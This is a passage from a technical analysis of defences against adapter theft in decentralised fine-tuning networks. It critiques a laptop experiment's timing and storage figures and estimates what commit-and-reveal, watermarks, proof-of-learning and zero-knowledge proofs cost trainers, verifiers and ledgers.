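It is also unclear how reliable the 100% is without the number of trials. A defence that misses a share m of thefts has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n thefts in a test. At the usual 95% confidence level, five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a defence that misses up to 45% of thefts. The limit falls to 26% with ten successes out of ten, and to 3% with 100 out of 100. Lui and colleagues do report the number of trials for other experiments in the same survey, with 60 tests of defences against poisoned training data and 18 of defences against model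 extraction.

The same laptop could have run a modest test of false alarms. Training 20 honest adapters at 4,498 seconds each would take about 25 hours and give 190 pairs to compare. These pairs wouldn't be fully independent, but they would show whether adapters trained separately on the same data tend to trigger an alarm. Making altered copies of the 20 adapters would take very little extra time.

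### Why the protection times aren't comparable

Lui and colleagues define the computational cost as the extra time the protection takes. Commit-and-reveal should add very little time, because a laptop can hash and encrypt a 10 MB adapter in well under a second, but the reported time is 6,247 seconds, or an hour and 44 minutes.

This figure most likely includes training the adapter. It works out to 62 seconds for each of the 100 steps, which is plausible for a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop. The proof-of-learning time works out to 45 seconds per step, so it probably includes training too.

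The run with proof-of-learning finished 29 minutes earlier than the run with commit-and-reveal, even though proof-of-learning adds work during training and commit-and-reveal adds almost none. The laptop may have been slower during one run, or the two times may include different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that proof-of-learning takes less computation.

The watermark's 893 seconds probably covers only the training on the 20 watermark examples. If it also covered the 200 conversations, the laptop would have done more training than in the commit-and-reveal run in a seventh of the time. If the adapter saw each watermark example four times, each pass would have taken about 11 seconds per example, compared with 8 seconds in the commit-and-reveal run and 6 in the proof-of-learning run.

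The 0.18 seconds for the zero-knowledge proof can't include any training of this model or measuring its loss on 1,000 examples, although Lui and colleagues call it the time for "complete protection and evaluation". The timing must start from a finished adapter, so the table compares the time to make a proof about an existing adapter with the time to train one.

The unprotected adapter, the one with commit-and-reveal and the one with a zero-knowledge proof also have the same loss, 1.710. Separate training runs would normally give slightly different losses, so Lui and colleagues probably used the same adapter for all three, or repeated its training exactly.

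They also report that the zero-knowledge proof was 5,000 times faster than "traditional cryptographic methods". Only the watermark's time in the table gives this ratio (893 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 4,960), and a watermark isn't a cryptographic method.

### What fits in a 7 KB training record

With LoRA, each checkpoint in a proof-of-learning training record must contain at least the adapter. One adapter from this experiment is 10 MB, about 1,400 times the 7 KB in the table. Keeping only the first and last adapters would take 20 MB, and saving one every ten steps would take about 100 MB. An exact replay would also require saving the optimizer's running averages, which are usually at least twice as large as the adapter.

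Seven kilobytes over 100 steps is about 70 bytes per step, enough for a 32-byte digest and a few numbers, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. The record was probably a training log. The digests could refer to checkpoints stored elsewhere, but then those checkpoints should count towards the storage total.

The verification time also suggests that the check used a log instead of recalculating gradients. Lui and colleagues describe the check as gradient verification, but it took 0.010 seconds, while recalculating the gradient for one step would take about 45 seconds at the speed of their own training run. The audit by Xia and colleagues, which replayed training steps for a model of this size, took more than two minutes.

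A program can check in a hundredth of a second that a log is complete and its entries are consistent, but this doesn't show that the training happened. A thief could forge a log with steadily falling losses and digests of random files, and the verifier wouldn't notice without requesting the files and replaying some steps. The experiment may have caught every thief only because none of them submitted a log.

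### How long it takes to check a trigger

The watermark in this experiment seems to be a trigger watermark, because Lui and colleagues checked it by evaluating the model on the animal and food examples. They report that this took less than a millisecond. However, they cite the 2017 paper by Uchida and colleagues, whose method writes bits into the weights.

To generate one word, a language model has to use nearly all its weights, which take up 14 GB here. Reading 14 GB in a millisecond requires a memory speed of 14,000 GB per second, and fast laptops reach a few hundred. Storing each weight in 4 bits would reduce the model to about 3.5 GB, but reading that in a millisecond is still far beyond a laptop.

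The reported time therefore probably covers only comparing the model's answers with the expected ones, not generating them. At 400 GB per second, the laptop would need at least 35 milliseconds for each token. If a verifier tried all 20 examples and each answer had ten tokens, generating the answers one after another would take about seven seconds, plus the time to load the model. That is still quick, but thousands of times longer than the reported time. The verifier also needs a machine that can run the model, unless someone else offers the model as a service.

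The 0.050 seconds for commit-and-reveal, by contrast, is believable, because comparing or hashing a 10 MB file in that time requires only 200 MB per second. The table ranks watermarks as the fastest to verify, but for a single adapter, commit-and-reveal should be faster.

### How much a 0.18-second proof can cover

Lui and colleagues say their zero-knowledge defence, which uses Groth16, verifies "model properties" without revealing sensitive information, but they don't specify which properties. Of the four claims in the previous section, possession is the simplest to prove, since the circuit only has to recompute the adapter's hash. If 0.18 seconds is too short to prove possession, it is also too short to prove the adapter's loss or training.

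The number of constraints is easy to estimate:

1. Groth16 commonly works with numbers of 254 bits. Each can hold 31 bytes of the adapter, so 10 MB fills about 323,000 numbers.
2. A hash tree over these numbers needs about one two-input hash per number, or 323,000 hashes in total.
3. Poseidon is a hash function designed for such circuits. identiPay's *Poseidon hashing*, the documentation of a project that uses it, gives about 250 constraints for each two-input hash. The whole adapter therefore needs about 81 million constraints.
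4. Consensys, the company behind the proof software gnark, reports a Groth16 speed of over 2 million constraints per second on large circuits. At 2 million, the proof would take about 40 seconds.

In 0.18 seconds, the same prover could handle 360,000 constraints. That would cover about 1,440 hashes, or 45 KB of data, which is less than half a percent of the adapter.

Direct measurements suggest an even longer time. *Prover time comparison of GKR+Groth16 vs. Groth16 for proving MiMC hashes* tested MiMC, another hash function suited to circuits. Groth16 took 78.2 seconds to prove 131,072 hashes, or about 1,680 per second. At that rate, proving the adapter's hashes would take a little over three minutes if each hash takes in one number.

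A better design could shorten this. *On Efficient and Secure Compression Modes for Arithmetization-Oriented Hashing* reports that an improved hash function, with trees that join more than two branches at a time, made proofs up to 2.5 times faster than Poseidon with an ordinary binary tree. The MiMC tests also included GKR, a method based on the sumcheck protocol. GKR proved the hashes, and Groth16 then proved that the GKR proof was valid. This took 181.2 seconds for about 8.4 million hashes, roughly 27 times faster than the estimate for Groth16 alone.

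| Method | Estimated time to prove a hash of the 10 MB adapter |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 with Groth16 | 33 minutes |
| MiMC with Groth16 | 3.2 minutes |
| Poseidon with Groth16 | 40 seconds |
| Improved hash and tree with Groth16 | 16 seconds |
| MiMC with GKR and Groth16 | 7 seconds |

The SHA-256 estimate uses identiPay's figure of 25,000 constraints per hash and the same speed of 2 million constraints per second. The seven-second figure for GKR is probably optimistic, because GKR works best with millions of hashes and the adapter needs far fewer. The hardware also differed between these sources. But even seven seconds is about 40 times longer than the reported 0.18 seconds, and Lui and colleagues attribute their speed to Groth16 and don't mention GKR.

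Their proof therefore almost certainly covers something much smaller than the adapter. The program might have hashed the file in the ordinary way and then proved a short statement about the digest, or about a few summary numbers. Such a proof would show that the prover knows the digest, but not that they have the weights. A verifier could detect an exact copy by hashing the submitted file and comparing the digests, but the proof would add little to that comparison.

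The reported storage is consistent with a small statement but doesn't confirm it, because a Groth16 proof fits easily into 600 bytes whatever it covers. But the prover's key grows with the circuit, and at the ratio of key size to constraints that Sheybani and colleagues measured, 81 million constraints would need a key of about 16 GB, which is larger than the base model. If the storage figure is supposed to include everything the defence requires, a proof about the whole adapter would be far from the smallest.

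### How much quality the watermark costs

The watermark is the only defence in the table with a clear effect on quality. It raised the loss from 1.710 to 1.924. If this is the usual cross-entropy per token, measured with natural logarithms, the perplexity rose by 24%, from 5.53 to 6.85.

The watermark's effect is probably not due to chance. It is about 16 times as large as the 0.013 difference under proof-of-learning, which may be typical of the variation between runs. But Lui and colleagues report only one loss per defence, so we can't tell how much the effect would vary if they repeated the training.

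The watermark studies discussed earlier found much smaller effects. For GPT-2, the text-quality score fell by at most about one point out of 69, and even CAMOMARK raised perplexity on general text by at most 1.6%. These studies used different models and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but none of them is evidence that a watermark has to raise perplexity by a quarter.

The small training set may explain the difference. The 20 watermark examples equal a tenth of the 200 conversations, and the animal and food examples may have had little in common with those conversations. In a run with 20,000 conversations, the same 20 examples would equal only a thousandth. The difference could also come from the order of training. If the 893 seconds was a separate round on the watermark examples alone, the adapter could have forgotten some of what it had learned from the conversations.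 Mixing both kinds of examples in the same round would probably reduce the damage.

Lui and colleagues could have tested these explanations by training another adapter with 20 ordinary examples in place of the watermark examples. If its loss had also risen, the extra training would have been the cause. Even so, their result is a good reason for operators of small nodes, who often fine-tune on little data, to measure the loss before and after adding a watermark.

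### Which conclusions hold up

The recommendation to use commit-and-reveal for competitions is the best supported, though by how the protocol works rather than by its measured overhead. Storage, the main drawback Lui and colleagues mention, also looks avoidable. Their implementation used 12.9 MB because it kept encrypted copies of the adapter and a transaction history. A basic commitment adds only a few dozen bytes to the adapter, which the trainer has to keep anyway.

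This experiment does not support the general recommendation of zero-knowledge proofs. The 0.18 seconds is probably the time to prove a short statement that a thief with the same file could also prove. Proving who trained the adapter takes far longer. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, proving the experiment's 100 steps would take hours on hardware much more powerful than a laptop.

Where quality matters, proof-of-learning, commit-and-reveal, and a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't require changing the training or rounding the weights are all reasonable choices. The lower loss is no reason to prefer proof-of-learning to the other two, and the storage and verification figures are too low for a record that a verifier can replay.

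Watermarks are probably still the simplest defence to add for someone who trains alone and wants to recognise a copy from its answers. The experiment doesn't show whether they are as simple to add in joint training, where individual marks can fade and a participant who knows the key to a shared mark may be able to remove it. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) proposes a threshold scheme for marking the shared model to deal with both problems.

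## What each defence costs a small node

The laptop experiment gave one protection time and one verification time per defence, but different parties do that work. The trainer produces the evidence once, while every verifier that judges the submission has to check it. A ledger also charges a fee for whatever it records or checks. A defence that takes the trainer a second may therefore take the whole network days, and one that takes the trainer days may take the network a second.

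All the estimates below are for the job that Lui and colleagues used in that experiment, which was to train a rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model in 100 steps of eight examples each.

### What the trainer computes

The audited run by Xia and colleagues is the best guide to training time on a good graphics card, as it used the same base model, rank and number of steps. It took 363 seconds on an RTX 6000D, with 32 examples per step instead of eight. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, a run with eight per step would take about 91 seconds on that card.

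Committing to the result adds almost no time. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, making a salted commitment to one step's record took 0.079 milliseconds, or about 8 milliseconds for 100 steps. A trigger watermark with 20 extra examples, repeated four times, adds a tenth to the training time, or about 9 seconds.

Proof-of-learning with exact replay requires deterministic calculations, which account for about 11 of the 91 seconds. Saving checkpoints adds little time if the computer writes them to disk while training continues. Doing so cut the pause for each checkpoint from 184 to 5.5 milliseconds.

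Proving the training takes far longer. At the speed Akgül and colleagues report for VFT, 100 steps would take 28 minutes at rank 8 and 52 minutes at rank 16 on their server. Doubling the text length from 2,048 tokens multiplied the proving time by 2.38, so short conversations might take less than 28 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because the base model is unnamed.

The earlier estimate of 3.4 to 6.9 hours for 100 steps with VeriLoRA is too low for this job, because Liao and colleagues timed steps with a single example. This job uses eight examples per step, so the proofs would take 27 to 55 hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of examples. The commitments could add up to 52 hours, based on the 232 seconds measured for one example with LLaMA-2 7B, but the trainer might be able to reuse the part that covers the frozen base model.

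| Defence | Trainer's extra time | Evidence to keep | One verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | Under 1 s | 32-byte salt | Under 1 s |
| Watermark (triggers) | 9 s | A few KB | About 0.1 s, plus loading the base model |
| Proof-of-learning | 11 s | 0.67 GB | About 2 min |
| Proof of training, VFT | 28 min on a server | 4.1 MB | 0.2 s |
| Proof of training, VeriLoRA | 27–55 h, plus commitments | 18–146 GB | 4–30 min |

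(The watermark's verification time assumes three triggers with one-word answers. The ranges for VeriLoRA's evidence and verification depend on whether one proof can cover all eight examples in a step as compactly as it covers one.)

### What the trainer stores

A checkpoint that a verifier can replay from must contain the optimizer's running averages as well as the adapter. The 10 MB adapter file holds about 5 million numbers of 2 bytes each. During training, the computer usually stores each number in 4 bytes, and the optimizer stores two running averages for it, also 4 bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per number, or 60 MB in total, close to the 60.6 MB that Xia and colleagues measured.

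The trainer stores the starting state and a checkpoint every ten steps, for a total of 11 checkpoints, or 0.67 GB. A verifier with a 100 Mbps connection can download them all in under a minute.

If the trainer instead updates all 7 billion weights, the same calculation gives 84 GB per checkpoint and 924 GB for the run. One checkpoint would take almost two hours to download, and the whole record 20 hours. The record would nearly fill a one-terabyte drive, and the trainer has to keep it until nobody can challenge it any more. Proof-of-learning is therefore realistic on a home computer for training adapters, but hardly for training full models.

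Saving fewer checkpoints reduces the trainer's storage but gives the verifiers more to compute. To check one randomly chosen step, a verifier has to replay three steps on average if checkpoints are five steps apart, and 5.5 if they are ten steps apart. With the wider spacing, the trainer stores about half as much, but checking ten chosen steps means replaying up to 55 steps on average instead of 30.

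Storage matters more in very long runs. Su and colleagues calculated that a million-step run that trains 24.9 million weights would produce 90.6 TiB of evidence with a checkpoint at every step, but 46.5 GiB with one every 2,000 steps.

### What a verifier needs

To check a **commit-and-reveal** submission, a verifier needs the file, the salt and the ledger entry. Any device that can download 10 MB can do this.

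Checking a **watermark** in the weights also requires little more than the file and the key, because the verifier only computes a few hundred weighted sums. Checking trigger prompts requires the whole base model, since the adapter can't produce output without it. The verifier must download 14 GB once and have enough memory to run the model. After that, the verifier can switch between adapters without reloading the base.

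A **proof-of-learning** verifier needs the base model, the training data, the checkpoints and a suitable graphics card. The audit by Xia and colleagues took 145 seconds, with about 120 spent replaying 34 steps and the rest spent loading the model and running other checks.

Checking only a sample of steps hardly saves any time on a job this short, though it becomes worthwhile when runs last for hours. The verifier could repeat all 100 steps in 91 seconds, or about two minutes with loading, and compare the final adapter with the submitted one. The trainer would then need to supply only the data, the settings and the random seed, and wouldn't need to store the 0.67 GB of checkpoints.

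A tolerance-based check such as OVIG also has to compare gradients. Comparing all 24.9 million gradient values took Su and colleagues 7.3 seconds per check. Comparing a random sample of 200,000 values took 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same limits, which would help a verifier with many submissions to judge.

A verifier may need neither the data nor a graphics card to check a **zero-knowledge proof**. Akgül and colleagues checked VFT's final proof in 0.18 seconds on a laptop. VeriLoRA doesn't merge its proofs of the training steps, so the verifier has to check them separately. At 2.2 seconds each for a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 proofs would take about four minutes and 800 would take about half an hour. A verifier who is allowed to see the data could repeat the training in less time than that.

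### What a ledger charges

The fee for a transaction on Ethereum, a public blockchain, is the gas it uses, a measure of work, multiplied by a gas price that changes constantly. The first two gas estimates below and the Groth16 estimate follow rules that Ethereum adopted between 2019 and 2021, which a later upgrade may have changed. The dollar amounts assume a gas price of one billionth of an ether and an ether price of $3,000, only to make the entries comparable.

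| Ledger operation | Gas | Example fee |
|---|---|---|
| Include a 32-byte digest in a transaction | 22,000 | $0.07 |
| Store the digest where other programs on the chain can read it | 44,000 | $0.13 |
| Check a Groth16 proof with a few public inputs | 220,000 | $0.66 |
| OVIG's commitments and random audit | 801,833 | $2.41 |
| Upload a 4.1 MB VFT proof, without checking it | 164 million | $492 |

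Most of the Groth16 figure comes from the pairing check, which takes 45,000 gas plus 34,000 for each of four pairs, or 181,000 in total. Su and colleagues measured the OVIG figure on a test version of Base, a network that bundles transactions before recording them on Ethereum. Gas prices on such networks are usually much lower than on Ethereum itself, so the fee on Base would probably be far below $2.41.

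A digest costs the same to record whatever it covers, so the trainer can combine the commitments for all 100 steps into one Merkle root and register a training record for the same fee as a file. A participant could also collect 100 trainers' commitments in one tree and post a single root. That would reduce each trainer's fee to a fraction of a cent, but the trainers would have to check before the deadline that the collector had included their commitments.

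Large proofs are better kept off the chain. Akgül and colleagues only emulated on-chain checking. Since 2025, Ethereum has charged about 40 gas per byte for transactions that mainly carry data, so uploading the proof would cost about 745 times as much as checking a Groth16 proof. The network can record the proof's digest on the chain and let verifiers check the file elsewhere. It could also replace the large proof with a Groth16 proof that the large one is valid, but the trainer would then have more to prove.

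### A round with 100 submissions and ten verifiers

Suppose 100 trainers each submit an adapter and all ten verifiers check every one. Each verifier downloads 1 GB of adapters, which takes 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Other resource use depends on the defence.

| Defence | Extra work for all trainers | Work for all verifiers | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-and-reveal | Under 2 min | Under 1 min | Downloads and ledger fees |
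| Watermark (triggers) | 15 min | 3 h | Running the model |
| Proof-of-learning | 18 min | 25 h | Replay |
| Proof of training, VFT | 93–187 GPU-hours | 3 min | Proving |
| Proof of training, VeriLoRA | 2,700–5,500 GPU-hours, plus commitments | 62–500 h | Proving |

With **commit-and-reveal**, the ledger records 100 commitments and 100 reveals. At the example prices, that comes to roughly $26, or 26 cents per trainer.

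For **watermarks**, the testing time depends heavily on the number of triggers and the length of the answers. The verifiers don't know whose model a thief might have copied, so they have to test each submission for the marks of the other 99 trainers. With three triggers per trainer and one-word answers, each verifier runs 29,700 prompts, which takes about 17 minutes at the 35 milliseconds per token estimated for a fast laptop. With 20 triggers and ten-token answers, as in the earlier estimate for the laptop experiment, the test would take 19 hours. In both cases, testing reveals the triggers to all ten verifiers, so the trainers would need new ones for the next round.

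With **proof-of-learning**, training all 100 adapters takes 2.5 hours and checking them takes ten times as long, because each of the ten verifiers repeats all the training. Assigning each submission to three randomly chosen verifiers would cut the total checking time to under eight hours. But if three of the ten verifiers are dishonest, they have an 18% chance of forming the majority in any given group of three, whereas they could never outvote the other seven if all ten checked every submission.

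A **proof of training** reverses this. The trainer proves the work once, and any number of verifiers can check it with little effort. VFT's 28 minutes on two to four GPUs amount to 56 to 112 GPU-minutes, while one replay takes about 1.5. The proof therefore saves computation only if more than 37 to 74 verifiers would otherwise repeat the training. These figures come from different hardware, so the break-even point is approximate, but ten verifiers are clearly too few. In a round of this size, the reason to choose a proof is to keep the data and weights secret.

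If the network only needs to score hidden adapters, a proof of loss takes less work because it covers the finished model and not each training step. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, committing to 7 billion weights takes 14 to 17 minutes. Entrants who use the same public base model could perhaps share one commitment to it. Each test text would then take a minute or two to prove. A thief could produce the same proof, so the network would still need another defence.

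### Three kinds of node

The estimates below apply these requirements to a phone with 8 GB of memory, a home computer with a 24 GB graphics card, and a server with several 80 GB processors. No study discussed here timed any of these defences on a phone.

| Node | As trainer | As verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, 8 GB | Can commit to and register an adapter, but can hardly train one for this base model | Hashes, weight marks and short proofs |
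| Home computer, 24 GB graphics card | Can train and watermark the adapter and keep a training record; might just manage VFT proofs | All of these, plus trigger prompts and replay |
| Server, several 80 GB processors | Can use all four defences | Can check all four, and can prove for others |

**The phone** can't load the base model at 16 bits per weight, because the model needs 14 GB and the phone has 8 GB of memory. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 3.5 GB and might run, but rounding can change some answers, so a missing trigger response would be weaker evidence that the weights weren't stolen. The phone could still check commitments and VFT's final proof. Even if checking the proof took ten times as long as on a laptop, it would finish in about two seconds. Sheybani and colleagues report that checking their watermark proofs takes less than a second and as little as a few kilobytes of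 communication, although they tested image classifiers. Downloading 1 GB of adapters per round may be the bigger problem on a mobile data plan.

**The home computer** can train the adapter if it processes one example at a time and updates the weights after every eight, as Lui and colleagues did. The base model leaves about 10 GB of memory for everything else. Xia and colleagues processed eight examples at once, and their run needed 54.6 GiB.

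A verifier with a 24 GB card can't split those eight examples into smaller groups, because that changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. An exact replay would then fail even if the trainer was honest. A network that wants home computers as verifiers should require trainers to process one example at a time and should pair them with verifiers who use the same type of card. OVIG's tolerance removes the need for matching cards. Su and colleagues set its limits using ten types of processor, several of which had only 20 or 24 GB of memory.

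A 24 GB card can barely handle proving with VFT. Peak memory at rank 8 was 23.6 GB, with a standard deviation of 1.1 GB, so some runs would probably exceed the card's memory. Akgül and colleagues intend such cards to prove only some of the steps. Proving ten of the 100 steps would take about three minutes at the server's speed, and longer on a home computer. If the network chose the ten steps at random after the trainer had committed to the run, it would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false step with 20 false steps among the 100.

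**The server** can produce a VFT proof in 28 minutes, or about 51 a day, so two servers could prove all 100 submissions in the round within a day. As a verifier with four processors, it could replay all 100 in about 40 minutes.

### Paying someone else to prove

A trainer with a phone or a home computer could rent a server to generate the proof. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, training the adapter would cost 5 cents, a VFT proof for this job about $2 to $4, and a VeriLoRA proof $54 to $111 plus the cost of the commitments.

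A zero-knowledge proof hides the training data, the adapter and the optimizer's state from verifiers, but the hired prover needs all of them to compute it. The trainer should therefore register a commitment before sending anything, and the proof's statement should include the trainer's key so that the prover can't submit the work as its own. Even then, the prover could leak the adapter to somebody outside the network. Hiring a prover is still more private than replay, because one stranger sees the data instead of ten.

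VFT allows a safer division of labour. The trainer proves each step locally and sends only the finished proofs to a server, which merges them into one. The step proofs are already zero-knowledge, so the server doesn't learn the data or the weights. But the trainer would still have to do more than 99% of the computation, because proving a step took 16.8 seconds, while merging 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes, or about 0.05 seconds per step.

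The prover can also run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden from the machine's owner. The trainer then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI software running in such environments. Akgül and colleagues found that VFT's training software took 3% to 6% longer to run in one. But they usually kept the secret data outside it, so protecting that data from a hired prover would probably add more time.

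### Checking only after a dispute

Most submissions are probably honest, so a network could accept them by default and replay only those that somebody challenges. If participants challenge five of the 100 submissions, the ten verifiers need about 76 minutes in total instead of 25 hours.

Verifiers can reduce this further if the trainer committed to the state after every step. The challenger repeats the run and compares digests with the trainer at the halfway point. If they match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this halving finds the first disputed step among 100 in at most seven comparisons. The verifiers then replay only that step, which takes about a second once they have loaded the model. This works only if both sides' computers give exactly the same results for honest work.

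This defence delays payment, because the network can't safely pay anyone until the time for challenges has passed. That period has to be long enough for a challenger to download the evidence and repeat the run, which takes a few minutes for this adapter but could take days for a full model. The trainer also has to stay reachable, because someone whose home computer is switched off during a challenge could lose the dispute despite having done the training.

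A challenge also requires the trainer to reveal the data and the checkpoints to the challenger and the verifiers. Su and colleagues state that OVIG doesn't protect the privacy of data in a dispute, so a competitor could challenge an honest trainer just to see the training data. Requiring a deposit from the challenger would discourage this, but it would also make it harder for a small node to challenge a real thief.

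Deposits can be a heavier burden on trainers than computation. Their size depends on the chance of detection, both in networks that wait for disputes and in those that audit at random, as OVIG does. Su and colleagues calculated the following deposits for their million-step run with five verifiers and a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

| Share of the run audited | Cost of the verifiers' work | Required deposit |
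|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 |

Auditing 10% instead of 1% costs about $11 more and reduces the deposit by almost $2,200. For networks with small nodes, the extra checking is clearly worthwhile. (The verifiers' work may be somewhat underestimated. Five verifiers who each replay 5% of a run repeat 25% of it between them, yet the reported overhead at that setting is 14.3%.)

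These deposits would probably be too low for a competition, because the calculation assumes that a cheating provider could have earned the same payment honestly and cheats mainly to save computation. A thief who could never have trained the winning model stands to gain the entire prize. If checks catch 10% of thefts and the prize is $100, the deposit has to exceed $900, even though the training costs only a few cents.
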